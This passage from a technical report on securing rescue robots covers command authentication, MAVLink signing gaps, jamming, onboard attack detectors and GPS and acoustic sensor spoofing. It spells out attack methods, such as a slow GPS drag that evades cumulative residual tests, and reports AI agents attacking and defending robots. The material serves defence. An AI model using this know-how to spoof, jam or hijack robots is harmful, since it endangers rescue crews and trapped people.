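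These measures add little delay. According to Sabouri, a full handshake in TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, while resuming a recent session takes under 10. On stairs, a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a legged robot miss a step, so a robot should be able to resume its session after a brief dropout without repeating the full handshake.

### Rejecting a recorded command

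Once the devices share a session key, the tablet adds a message authentication code (MAC) to every command. This is a short tag that it computes from the key, a counter and the command:

tag = MAC(K, counter, command)

The robot computes the tag itself and rejects the command if the result differs from the tag it received. An attacker without K cannot make a valid tag, and any change to the message invalidates its tag. The counter goes up with every message, and the robot accepts only a number higher than the last one it accepted.

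Suppose the operator of the example robot sends message 41, "forward half a metre". The robot checks the tag, moves and stores the number 41. A bystander records the message. The operator sees a hole and sends message 42, "stop". When the bystander replays the recording, the tag is correct because the tablet made it, but the robot rejects the command because 41 is lower than 42. If the bystander changes the number to 43, the tag no longer matches. Even if the count restarts from 1 the next day, the old tag fails because the session key is new. Based on INCIBE's description, a Vision 60 running version 0.27.2 would have accepted the first replay.

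A counter does not stop an attacker from delaying a command. If an attacker blocks message 43, "forward", and delivers it ten seconds later, the robot accepts it because it has received no newer message. Movement commands therefore also need an expiry time, perhaps half a second, and the two devices need synchronized clocks.

The MAC must also travel all the way from the tablet to the robot. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with a drone on a 5G mobile network. The researchers altered a command inside a compromised base station, after the network had removed its own encryption. The drone carried out the altered command while the operator's station showed a normal session. A compromised relay drone above a collapsed building could alter commands in the same way if each radio hop were encrypted separately and nothing protected the command along the whole route.

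### MAVLink signing and its gaps

The first version of MAVLink had no authentication, but MAVLink 2 adds optional message signing. The signing works like a message authentication code (MAC), with the same secret key at both ends, unlike the signature on a firmware update.

Each signed message carries 13 extra bytes, according to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*. One byte identifies the radio link, six hold a timestamp and six hold the signature. The sender joins a 32-byte secret key to the message, runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a fixed-length number, and keeps the first 48 bits:

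signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

There are about 281 trillion possible signatures, so an attacker sending 1,000 guesses a second would need about 8,900 years to try them all.

The timestamp serves as the counter, measured in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015. The receiver discards a message if its timestamp is older than the previous one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. This blocks a replayed "forward" command, whose timestamp is old. But a "forward" command delayed by up to a minute could still be accepted if nothing newer had arrived from that sender on that link.

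Many drones do not use signing, which is the bigger problem. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off by default in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and switching it on has no effect until someone installs a key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates the missing authentication at 9.3 out of 10, because one type of MAVLink message gives the sender a command line on the autopilot. The remedy is to turn signing on. The US advisory on this flaw, which Fixed Intel reposted, lists emergency services among the sectors concerned.

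Signing does not encrypt messages, so anyone in range can still read the robot's position and status. Video normally travels outside MAVLink, so it needs its own protection. PX4 also accepts three types of message without a signature, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. Two of them report nearby aircraft and collision threats, so PX4 could accept a forged warning.

As *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes, all devices in the network need the same key, so the robot cannot tell the brigade's tablet from any other device that has it. If one tablet goes missing, the brigade has to replace the key on all the others. MAVLink allows several keys, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one per link.

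A battery change can also weaken replay protection. PX4 saves the latest timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but most crews just pull the battery. The saved time then reverts to when someone last set the key. A robot under concrete, with no satellite signal to correct its clock, could accept commands recorded earlier that day until a genuine one arrives. Saving the time every minute, as MAVLink recommends, would reduce how many old commands the robot could accept. A new session key at each start would block commands recorded before the restart, but MAVLink signing keeps using the same long-term key.

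Finally, a command with a valid signature can still be harmful. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) considers a disgruntled employee who uses a control station to send commands that look harmless but cause damage. The paper proposes software that checks during operation whether messages follow the protocol's rules. This could catch a command that makes no sense at that moment, but probably not an ordinary instruction to search the wrong room.

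### One operator in control

Even with authentication, the robot needs a rule for who is in charge when two genuine tablets connect. It should allow one controlling session and let other approved users only watch. To transfer control, the current operator offers it and the next one accepts. The robot then stops taking movement commands from the old tablet and shows both operators who is driving. With these rules, the modified app in CVE-2026-12990 would need a valid credential to join, and the operator would see it in the list of connected users. If the controlling tablet breaks, nobody can offer control, so a supervisor needs a credential that lets them take over after a short warning.

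Sabouri warns that an emergency stop in mid-stride can make a walking robot fall, and CVE-2026-12989 let anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi trigger one. A stop command sent over the network should therefore require authentication, but the robot could accept it from any approved user, not just the one in control. A stop button on the casing can work for anyone without authentication.

### Keeping the link when someone jams it

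With sound authentication, an attacker between the tablet and the robot could no longer forge commands but could still block them. Jamming has the same effect, and cryptography cannot help against it, because the robot then has no message to check. (Flooding the robot with traffic can also block commands, but it needs other remedies.)

What matters is how strong the operator's signal is compared with the jamming. Sabouri cites a finding that, at one common Wi-Fi speed, practically every message fails once the signal is less than about 2.5 times as strong as the jamming. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the tablet is 100 metres from the robot, and a jammer with ten times the tablet's power is 200 metres away:

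signal ÷ jamming = (1 ÷ 100²) ÷ (10 ÷ 200²) = 0.4

The link fails, but a directional antenna that sends ten times as much power towards the robot raises the ratio to 4, which is enough for the link to work. The antenna also picks up less jamming on the return path, unless the jammer is in the same direction as the robot. Somebody has to keep it pointed the right way, which is difficult once the robot turns a corner.

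A relay shortens the distance each signal has to travel. If a drone with the same power as the tablet hovers 25 metres from the robot, the ratio at the robot is 6.4. But the drone is still about 100 metres from the tablet, so if it is 200 metres from the jammer, the ratio at the drone is 0.4 and the tablet's commands never reach the drone. The team would need the directional antenna as well, or more relays. In a mesh, several relays pass messages along whichever path works, so the hops are shorter and jamming one relay doesn't necessarily cut off the robot.

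Frequency hopping makes jamming harder. The two radios change channel many times a second, in an order they compute from a shared key. A jammer that cannot predict the order has to cover every channel to block every message. If there are 50 channels and it spreads its power evenly, each gets a fiftieth, and the ratio in the example rises from 0.4 to 20. If it concentrates on five channels, it blocks about a tenth of the messages, which the tablet can resend. A powerful enough jammer will still block the link. Very fast hopping can also cause the radios to lose synchronization when messages drop out, and Sabouri found no tests of how this affects a walking robot.

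A second radio helps most when one jammer cannot easily block both links, as with Wi-Fi and a mobile network. According to Sabouri, switching links after a failure can take about two seconds, but a robot walking on difficult ground needs to switch within 0.2 seconds. Sending over both links at once is therefore better. These figures are engineering estimates more than test results, since only 15 of the survey's 130 or so sources tested four-legged robots directly. The second radio also gives attackers another entry point, as the Vision 60's mobile connection shows. Even with all these measures, the link may fail, so the robot needs a safe way to behave without it.

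### When several agencies have to connect

Responders reasonably object to strict authentication because, in a joint operation, a crew may have to take over another agency's robot within minutes, at night and without internet. Crews who expect the robot to lock them out will share one password and never change it. Sabouri reports a similar problem with ROS 2's security features, which many teams leave off because setting up the certificates is so much work.

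Agencies that expect to work together can issue credentials in advance. Each agency signs certificates for its own tablets, and each robot stores the public keys of the partner agencies. A partner's tablet can then prove its identity without an internet connection. Ten robots and 20 tablets need 30 certificates, whereas a separate secret for every pairing would mean 200. Advance credentials do not help unexpected volunteers or foreign teams, and there were many of both in La Guaira. An offline robot also cannot receive notice that a partner's tablet has just been stolen.

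Short-lived keys limit the damage from a theft. An incident commander could give a tablet a key that lets it drive one robot until the end of a 12-hour shift. If someone steals the tablet, the key expires when the shift ends, even if nobody can reach the robot to revoke the key. But shifts overrun, and a key that expires during a search could strand the robot. Expiry should therefore block new sessions without ending the current one.

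Physical pairing is probably the best way to give unexpected teams access. The new operator connects a tablet to the robot by cable, and the robot gives it a new key. PX4, an open-source autopilot, already accepts new signing keys only over USB. Using a cable also avoids sending the key by radio, which matters because the setup command for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, sends the key unencrypted, as its *Packet Signing* page warns.

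Physical access to the robot does not prove that someone should control it. The Vision 60's open ports let anyone with a cable onto its internal network. Pairing should therefore require approval from the current operator or a supervisor as well as physical access, and it has to happen before the robot goes into the rubble. When the robot comes back, one button should erase all the borrowed keys, so that a tired crew does not have to erase them one by one.

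## A rescue robot under a flood of traffic: detecting an attack on board

A robot with a well-protected operator link can reject forged commands, but it has to receive each message before it can check it. An attacker can therefore delay genuine commands by flooding the robot with worthless traffic. The robot needs to detect the attack by itself, because the flood may also cut it off from anyone who could warn it. Researchers at the University of Greenwich in London studied this problem on a small rescue robot between 2014 and 2017. The work is early and the robot was simple, but the measurements show why a reliable alarm is hard to build.

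### The 2014 experiment

Vuong and colleagues used a four-wheeled robot. Its Linux computer received the operator's commands and passed them to a microcontroller that drove the motors. Sensors measured how fast the rear wheels turned. In normal use, about 586 bytes a second reached the robot. The researchers then flooded it with 7.86 million bytes a second, more than 13,000 times as much.

That was about 63% of what the network connection could carry. Vuong (2017) explains in *Cyber-physical intrusion detection for robotic vehicles* that a connection with that average load is already completely full at some moments, so messages get lost or arrive late. When the operator's signal dropped, the robot's fail-safe stopped the motors, and they restarted when the signal returned. In a run at constant speed, the robot halted four times.

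In another run, the operator's computer told the robot to drive slowly for six seconds, fast for six and slowly again for six. The robot halted six times, and the change to the higher speed came 2.5 seconds late, compared with a normal delay of 0.4 seconds. The run took seven seconds longer than it should have. Commands had piled up in a queue, so the robot carried them out late.

In rubble, a late command could be more dangerous than a halt. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 1.25 metres in 2.5 seconds, which may be too far if the operator has just seen a hole. An expiry time on each command would prevent this, though the robot would stand still more often.

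The halts also helped reveal the attack. The team installed Snort, a widely used program that raises an alert when the number of suspicious packets passes a threshold. For the first ten seconds, they sent a weaker flood. The robot halted, but Snort raised no alert. When they increased the traffic, Snort raised an alert and the halts grew longer.

So the robot's movement can reveal an attack before a network detector does, but how much earlier depends on the threshold the researchers set for Snort. A lower threshold would have given an earlier alert, but probably also more false alerts. During a rescue, a halt is also weak evidence of an attack, because the fail-safe stops the robot whenever the link drops, and concrete can also block the signal.

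### How a decision tree recognises an attack

The detector in *Decision Tree-based Detection of Denial of Service and Command Injection attacks* (Vuong, Loukas and colleagues, 2015) combined four network and computing measurements (incoming traffic, outgoing traffic, processor load and disk writes) with four physical ones (wheel speed, vibration, power and electric current). The team tested it against traffic floods and against false commands, in which a second computer sent "stop" or "turn left" while the operator was driving the robot forward.

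A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether incoming traffic is above a certain level and, if so, the next might be whether the motors are drawing an unusual current. The answers lead to a result of "attack" or "no attack". The researchers gave a learning program, C5.0, recordings in which every moment was correctly labelled, and the program selected questions that separated attack moments from the rest well.

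A good question leaves groups that are less mixed than before. If a share p of the moments in a group are attacks, the usual measure of how mixed it is, called entropy, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a group of only one kind. Suppose we have 100 moments, half of them attacks, so H is 1. A question about incoming traffic splits them into one group with 48 attack moments and 12 normal ones (H = 0.72) and another with 2 attack moments and 38 normal ones (H = 0.29). The average H, weighted by group size, is 0.55, so the question has reduced the uncertainty by 0.45. C5.0 uses such reductions to choose each question, then repeats the process within each group.

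Vuong puts the finished tree's processing time at 0.71 milliseconds for each second of data, which is low enough for even a cheap robot.

| Measurements used | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 93.81% | 4.56% | 8.76% |
| Four network and computing | 82.81% | 25.91% | 3.45% |
| Four physical | 64.40% | 50.21% | 12.59% |

The false-positive rate is the share of attack-free moments that the detector wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of attack moments it misses. Accuracy is the share of all moments it judges correctly, so it depends on how many of them are attacks. The three rates in each row are consistent only if about 39% of the test moments were attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore have been about 61% accurate, almost as accurate as one using only the physical measurements.

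Adding the physical measurements to the other four cut false positives by more than 80% but more than doubled the share of attack moments missed. With only network and computing data, the tree relied mainly on incoming traffic and processor load. A false "stop" command adds little traffic, so the tree probably had to flag small changes, many of which were harmless.

With all eight measurements, the tree used incoming traffic in every decision and electric current in nearly every one. It could then check for a second sign, such as motors that keep stopping and starting, before reporting an attack. This check prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the tree miss moments during an attack when the robot happens to be driving normally, such as the seconds between two halts.

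### What the false alarms would cost

A rescue robot spends nearly all its working life not under attack, so the false-positive rate matters most to its crew. If the rates in the table held, an hour without any attack would contain:

All eight measurements: 3,600 s × 4.56% ≈ 164 seconds of false alarm

Network and computing only: 3,600 s × 25.91% ≈ 933 seconds of false alarm

That is under three minutes in one case and more than 15 minutes in the other. We can't tell from these totals how many separate alarms the operator would see. The 164 seconds could be one long alarm, which the operator might investigate once and dismiss, or a one-second alarm about every 22 seconds, which would make most people switch the detector off.

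Even when there is an attack, most alarms may be false. Suppose an hour contains one minute of attack and 59 minutes of normal operation. The share of alarm time that is real is:

real alarm time ÷ (real alarm time + false alarm time)

With all eight measurements, the detector flags about 55 of the 60 attack seconds and 161 of the normal ones, so roughly a quarter of the flagged seconds are attack seconds. With only the network and computing measurements, it flags 58 attack seconds and 917 normal ones, and that share falls to 6%.

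One remedy is to raise the alarm only after three suspicious seconds in a row. If false positives were independent from one second to the next, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0456³, or about one false alarm every three hours. The improvement would be smaller in practice because false positives would cluster, since a steep pile of rubble strains the motors for longer than a second. The operator would also get the warning two seconds later.

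### Testing on data the tree had not seen

The conditions of the 2015 test favoured the detector. The robot stood on a stand with its wheels off the floor and drew mains power, to keep friction and a draining battery from disturbing the measurements. This was a reasonable way to begin, but the tree's second most important source of evidence was electric current, which on a real site would also change whenever the robot climbed, slipped or pushed against something.

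The test was also easier than it looks. The researchers made five recordings, 809 seconds in all, and trained on a random 30% of the points from each of two, one of a flood and one of an attack with "stop" commands. They tested on the other 70% of those points and on the three remaining recordings. Judging by the recordings' lengths, about half of the test points came from the same runs as the training data.

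Those points were often near copies of each other. The robot measured its traffic and current only once a second, and the researchers calculated values in between to get 50 points per second. A test point could therefore lie a fiftieth of a second from a training point and have almost the same values. The tree could do well on such a point without having learned anything that would apply to a new attack.

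A second paper from 2015, *Performance evaluation of cyber-physical intrusion detection on a robotic vehicle*, shows how much this matters. Vuong, Loukas and Gan trained a separate decision tree for each of four attacks and kept back a fifth of the data for a final check. Two of the attacks used malicious software already on the robot, one to delay its network traffic and the other to keep its processor busy. In the table, the first figure is for network and computing measurements only, and the second is for all eight measurements.

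| Attack | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 90.47% → 66.70% | 15.77% → 10.76% | 7.26% → 41.44% |
| False commands | 72.80% → 81.99% | 31.79% → 29.60% | 22.34% → 5.74% |
| Software delaying the network | 79.70% → 80.92% | 21.42% → 25.70% | 18.99% → 11.31% |
| Software loading the processor | 85.31% → 85.24% | 21.16% → 5.43% | 6.76% → 26.18% |

Every tree had scored above 94% on data that more closely resembled the training data. On the held-out data, the physical measurements clearly helped detect false commands but made the flood detector much worse, and it missed four in ten attack moments. False commands made the robot jitter in a steady pattern, whereas the flood made it stop irregularly, and a tree trained on one set of irregular stops may not recognise the next.

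These results also make the estimate of 164 seconds look optimistic. A robot cannot know which attack is coming, so it would have to run all four trees at once. At the rates in the table, the tree for false commands alone would produce nearly 18 minutes of false alarm an hour.

The physical measurements sped up detection on average. With all eight measurements, the trees detected each attack within one to two seconds, and in one case the time fell from 2.34 to 1.04 seconds. The gain is less certain than it looks, because there were only nine attack periods, and a detector that often raises false alarms will sometimes detect an attack quickly by chance.

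### Stronger detectors and where to run them

In his thesis, Vuong replaced the decision tree with a neural network that also uses data from the preceding moments. Its average accuracy over three types of attack was 89.03%, compared with 72.10% for the tree. However, much simpler statistical methods came close to the network's accuracy, and one slightly beat it on floods.

The neural network needed more computing power than the robot could easily provide, so Vuong had the robot send its data to a remote server. This worked over good connections, but in his model of a very unreliable network, the server could not check every second of data. A robot under concrete, flooded with traffic, may have a connection that poor. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), an overview of software that defends machines without human help, notes that malicious software may begin by cutting or faking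 the link to a remote monitoring centre. A robot therefore needs at least a basic detector on board, even if a server runs a better one.

Later detectors have scored higher, but on narrower tests. The University of South Australia (2023) announced that a neural network on a replica of a US Army ground robot had stopped 99% of attacks, with false positives below 2%. The researchers had trained it to recognise one type of attack, in which someone intercepts messages between two parties. If the 2% applied to time, the robot could spend up to 72 seconds an hour on false alarms.

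Attacks that nobody has recorded before are much harder to detect. *Securing Swarms* (2025), a paper on robots that run ROS 2, describes an earlier simulation in which researchers flooded the robots' internal messaging. The best detector trained on labelled attacks reached 97% accuracy, while one trained without labels reached 64%. The paper also notes that few recordings of attacks on such robots exist. Legged robots also leave a detector very little time. Sabouri estimates that corrupted sensor data can make a four-legged robot lose its balance in under 50 milliseconds, whereas the trees in the second Greenwich paper took at least a second to detect an attack.

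### The Robot Immune System test

The most recent work uses AI agents to respond to attacks as well as detect them. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026), a paper mainly about EU certification, reports a test of the Robot Immune System, a product made by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. The product combines a firewall, tighter security settings and activity logs with an AI agent that runs continuously on the robot. In the test, another AI agent attacked a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower, first without the product installed and then with it.

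On the G1, the attacker achieved 79% of its objectives without the defensive product and 14% with it. On the mower, the share fell from 75% to 8%. With the product installed, the attacker never gained full control of the G1 or overrode the mower's safety functions. The paper reports that the defender flagged the intrusion in under 8 seconds on the G1 and under 12 on the mower, but describes these timings as illustrative.

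The reductions are large, and the attacks exploited real flaws in commercial robots. But the test leaves out most of what a fire brigade would need to know. The paper reports neither the number of attempts behind its percentages nor a false-alarm rate. The percentages could come from a test with as few as 14 objectives on the G1 and 12 on the mower.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the AI agent contributed, because the July test compared the whole package with no protection at all. A manufacturer could make some fixes without an agent, such as closing an open service on the mower before selling it. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had written that the product's fixed rules were not designed to stop attackers who use AI, which is a reason to add an agent.

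Fast detection does not guarantee a good response, as an earlier test on computer networks shows. *Certifying Ghosts* cites that test in support of AI defenders and says that a small model, alias2-mini, detected an attacker ten times faster than a leading one. The original study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which Mayoral-Vilches also co-wrote, gives a fuller account. The small model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but it changed no passwords or keys and locked itself out of the system. The attacker did as well as it would have with no defender. On a robot in rubble, the same mistake could lock out the crew.

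### What an alarm should trigger

Vuong suggests matching the response to the detector's confidence and the possible harm. A robot could stop when a serious attack is likely, slow down when the evidence is weaker, and only inform the operator when the suspected attack cannot affect its movement. The threshold for stopping needs to be higher in a rescue than in a factory, because someone may die as a result of the delay.

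The false-alarm arithmetic gives a rough way to set the threshold. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the harm that a response prevents in a real attack, and C the harm it causes after a false alarm. The response is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier example with one minute of attack in an hour, p was about 25% with all eight measurements, so a response must prevent at least three times as much harm as it causes. With only the network and computing measurements, p was 6%, and the required ratio rises to about 16. Nobody can measure B and C exactly during a search, but a crew can decide beforehand which responses do little enough harm to run automatically.

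The example robot in the collapsed apartment block can refuse connections from new devices with almost no disruption, because the crew paired the tablet before the search began. Slowing down would delay the search a little. Changing the keys could cut off the operator, so the robot should request approval first. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also propose AI agents that write and install their own software repairs while a robot is running. During a search, a repair for a suspected fault could cause a real one, so such repairs should normally wait until the robot is back outside.

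An attacker can also exploit an automatic stop. If suspicious traffic is enough to halt the robot, someone with a weak transmitter can stop the search by setting off the alarm. In the July 2026 test, the defended mower halted, which makes sense for a machine with blades on a lawn. A rescue robot should stop only if continuing is clearly more dangerous than stopping, for example when it is moving towards a person and no longer responds to the operator. In less clear cases, it could switch to a simpler controller.

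When an attacker floods the robot with traffic, the robot can discard packets from unknown senders before they reach its main programs. This protects the processor but does not free the connection, which the packets have already filled. The relay drone should therefore filter traffic before passing it on, limit how much each sender can transmit, and reserve part of the connection for the operator's commands. If the attacker floods the radio channel directly, the relay cannot filter out the traffic, and the team has to change channels or use a second radio.

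The warning may not get through a flooded link, so the robot should send it as a short message over a second radio if it has one, and the tablet should raise its own alarm when regular status reports stop arriving. Both should keep a record of traffic and movement from the minutes around the alarm so that the crew can later tell whether the cause was an attack or a bad radio connection. Records of false alarms are also worth keeping, because testing a detector on a stand doesn't show what a robot's current and traffic look like in real rubble.

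## False satellite signals and other attacks on sensors

A false sensor reading enters through a channel that the robot has to keep open, and the robot acts on it. Unlike a flood of traffic, it doesn't change the robot's network measurements, so an onboard detector that relies on them can't pick it up. In 2012, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite signals to make a civilian drone descend, without touching its software or its operator link.

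### The Texas drone test

The test took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a 4.5 kg drone about 1.5 metres long, similar to those police used. The team had not modified it. It hovered by itself about 18 metres above a sandy basin, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away.

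A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The team sent the drone's antenna stronger signals that closely matched the real ones, and the receiver switched to them without any visible break. The team then changed these false signals so that the drone seemed to be rising, and the autopilot flew it downwards to compensate. This happened in each of the last three demonstrations, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

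The drone had an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. But it used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, so the false signals still affected its height estimate.

Besides a strong transmitter, the attacker needed to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, because the autopilot was no longer holding the drone in place. Causing a crash was fairly easy, but steering precisely was hard, and the team showed only short-term control. Shepard and his co-authors estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build such a transmitter from scratch in a year. They also warned that a cheap signal simulator would be enough to disrupt a drone's navigation, and that software-based radio was making such attacks easier.

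Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later analysed the theory behind such attacks in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They distinguish overt spoofing from covert spoofing, in which the attacker tries to avoid detection by the receiver and by the drone's navigation software.

In the example of the collapsed apartment block, the relay drone is the easiest target for this attack. It hovers in the open and uses satellite positioning to stay in place, much as the Hornet Mini did. If it drifts away from the gap in the roof, the tracked robot inside loses contact with its operator.

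### Interference with rescue and ambulance flights

*How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) explains that satellite signals are easy to overpower because they travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak. Armies cause most of the interference, often to throw off enemy drones and missiles, and it also affects civilian aircraft. *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (El Mostrador, 2026) reports a worldwide average of more than 800 affected flights a day in 2026. The published cases from emergency work mostly involve crewed aircraft, but drones use the same signals.

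In the most serious recent case, an air ambulance was flying across New Mexico to collect a patient on the night of 13–14 May 2026 while the US military jammed GPS in the area. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the agency that investigates US transport accidents, the crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The military paused the jamming at the controllers' request. When the crew reported that they could see their destination, a supervisor said that jamming could resume. About five minutes later, the aircraft hit a mountain in the dark, killing both pilots and both flight nurses.

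The report does not give a cause for the crash. A notice to pilots had announced the jamming, and the crew could have used ground-based navigation or flown by sight. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. Todd Humphreys, whose team ran the 2012 test at the same range, thinks the military was probably jamming GPS to stop its own spoofing tests from misleading civilian aircraft, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). If he is right, the military considered it safer for aircraft to lose their GPS position than to receive a false one.

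After the crash, US wildfire agencies warned their drone crews about GPS interference. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) lists functions a drone may lose if it loses GPS, including automatic return home, obstacle avoidance and the virtual fence that keeps it inside a permitted area. It adds that malicious interference remains rare in the continental United States.

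The best-known report of spoofing on a relief mission is less certain. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, India sent six military transport aircraft with supplies and rescue teams, and all the missions succeeded. ThePrint's *IAF planes faced GPS spoofing in Myanmar's airspace while carrying relief materials* cites unnamed military sources who said that most of the crews received false GPS signals and switched to inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's own movements. The air force publicly mentioned only GPS "unavailability", according to Mathrubhumi's *IAF denies GPS spoofing claims during Myanmar relief effort*, and India TV's *Operation Brahma* (2025) calls the interference jamming.

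Jamming and false satellite signals occur almost daily in northern Norway. In 2026, police and the communications regulator measured the interference from a helicopter near the Russian border and found signal loss down to an altitude of about 550 metres, compared with about 1,200 metres the winter before, according to The Barents Observer's *Jamming now occurring at lower altitudes*. A Norwegian state secretary said in November 2025 that the interference made air ambulance helicopters' work harder, according to The Gaze's *Russia's Arctic GPS Jamming Disrupts Norwegian Air Ambulance Flights*. Small drones usually fly below 120 metres, so these measurements do not show that rescue drones there are affected yet.

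In July 2025, the Svalbard airport that houses the search-and-rescue helicopters warned pilots of GPS jamming and spoofing. *Someone is messing with GPS signals in Svalbard airspace* (Nilsen, 2025) reports that nobody knew the source and that the regulator measured no disturbance at ground level.

Civilians can jam satellite signals too. In 2021, monitoring stations helped Norwegian authorities find a jamming device near an air ambulance base in Trondheim, according to ESA's *NAVISP jamming monitors being used to apprehend offenders* (2021).

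### How a robot estimates its position

No single sensor gives a robot a good position estimate all the time. Wheel or track sensors give smooth, fast readings, but their errors add up over distance. Satellite readings can limit this drift because their errors do not build up, although they jump about by a few metres. The robot therefore combines the two, which is called sensor fusion. This is usually done with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the robot's position and corrects the prediction. The Hornet Mini used a version of this filter.

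Suppose the tracked robot drives along a straight street, so that one number describes its position. Each second, it adds the distance its tracks report to its last estimate, which gives a prediction p. The satellite receiver then reports a position z. The robot corrects its prediction by a fraction K of the residual r:

r = z − p

new estimate = p + K × r

K depends on how far the robot trusts each source. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is σp for the prediction and σz for the satellite reading, then:

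K = σp² ÷ (σp² + σz²)

If the typical error is 1.3 metres for the prediction and 2.7 metres for the satellite reading, K is about 0.2, so the robot shifts its position estimate about a fifth of the way from the prediction towards the satellite reading. For example, if the prediction is 20 metres and the receiver reports 24, the residual is 4 metres and the new estimate is 20.8 metres.

### Testing the residual

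The same numbers show how large a residual should normally be. When both sources are working, its standard deviation is:

σr = √(σp² + σz²) = √(1.3² + 2.7²) ≈ 3 metres

If the errors follow a bell curve, 99% of residuals lie within 2.58 standard deviations of zero. A robot that accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore flags a reading when:

|r| > 2.58 × 3 ≈ 7.7 metres

Any residual test would immediately catch crude spoofing that causes a large jump in position. In May 2026, for example, a British air force plane over Estonia suddenly reported that it was 300 kilometres away in Russia, moving over a lake at 11 kilometres an hour, according to El Mostrador.

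A slow drag is much harder to catch. Suppose the robot is standing still and the attacker moves the false position away at 0.6 metres per second. Each second, the robot's estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the false position. The gap between them stops growing at 3 metres, because a fifth of 3 metres is 0.6 metres and the estimate is then moving as fast as the false position. After a minute, the false position is 36 metres away and the estimate is about 34 metres out, but the average residual is still only 3 metres because the robot is comparing the attacker's signal with a prediction that the attacker has already shifted.

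With a 3-metre bias, random errors will still push about 6% of residuals over the 7.7-metre limit, compared with the normal 1%. But at one reading a second, that 1% already causes 36 false alarms an hour, so the crew would probably already be ignoring the alarms.

### Adding up small errors

A cumulative test looks for residuals that keep pointing the same way. The robot keeps a running sum. Each second it adds the new residual and subtracts a small allowance, here 1.5 metres, and it never lets the sum fall below zero:

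sum = max(0, previous sum + r − 1.5)

Ordinary errors are negative about as often as they are positive, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. A steady bias of 3 metres adds an average of 1.5 metres a second, so the sum passes a threshold of 15 metres after about ten seconds. A second sum, with the sign of the residual reversed, detects a bias in the opposite direction.

The table compares the two tests at one reading a second. The delay runs from the moment the bias reaches 3 metres.

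| Test | Alarm above | False alarms with no attack | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual | 7.7 metres | 36 an hour | 17 seconds |
| Single residual | 12.6 metres | One in about 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| Cumulative | 15 metres | About 8 an hour | 10 seconds |
| Cumulative | 28 metres | One in about 10 hours | 19 seconds |

At a false-alarm rate a crew could tolerate, the cumulative test takes 19 seconds to detect the bias and the single test takes 24 minutes. The bias also takes several seconds to build up, so even the cumulative test raises the alarm about 25 seconds after the attack begins. That is too late for a drone hovering over a gap in a roof, because its position estimate is already off by roughly 13 metres.

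A more patient attacker can also get past the cumulative test. A drag of 0.1 metres per second produces a bias of only half a metre, which is less than the allowance. The 28-metre test would take more than an hour on average to raise an alarm, and by then the estimate would be hundreds of metres out. Norwegian engineers demonstrated such a slow attack in 2024 at Jammertest, an annual exercise on the island of Andøya. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) reports that they raised the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes until a map display put the test site in the Norwegian Sea. The Hornet Mini could fly for only about 20 minutes, so a battery-powered drone may land before such an attack has gone far, but a ground robot may sit in one place for hours.

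The robot can keep a second position estimate that never uses satellite readings. False signals cannot shift this estimate, so if they move the satellite position by 0.6 metres per second, the gap between the two after a minute is 36 metres instead of 3. But an estimate based only on the movement of the robot's tracks also drifts, and the robot has to allow for that drift before it raises an alarm.

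All these figures apply only if errors from one second to the next are unrelated. Near buildings they often aren't, because a signal that bounces off a wall can shift the position in one direction for as long as the robot stays there, which registers in the cumulative test as a drag.

### Sound aimed at gyroscopes

A gyroscope measures how fast a robot is turning. The cheap type used in drones and phones has a tiny moving mass on a chip. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) explains that sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate strongly, which causes the chip to register turns that are not happening. A drone relies on its gyroscope to stay level, so its motors respond to the false turns.

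In 2015, Yunmok Son and colleagues tested 15 kinds of gyroscope and found seven that sound could disturb. They then aimed sound at two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

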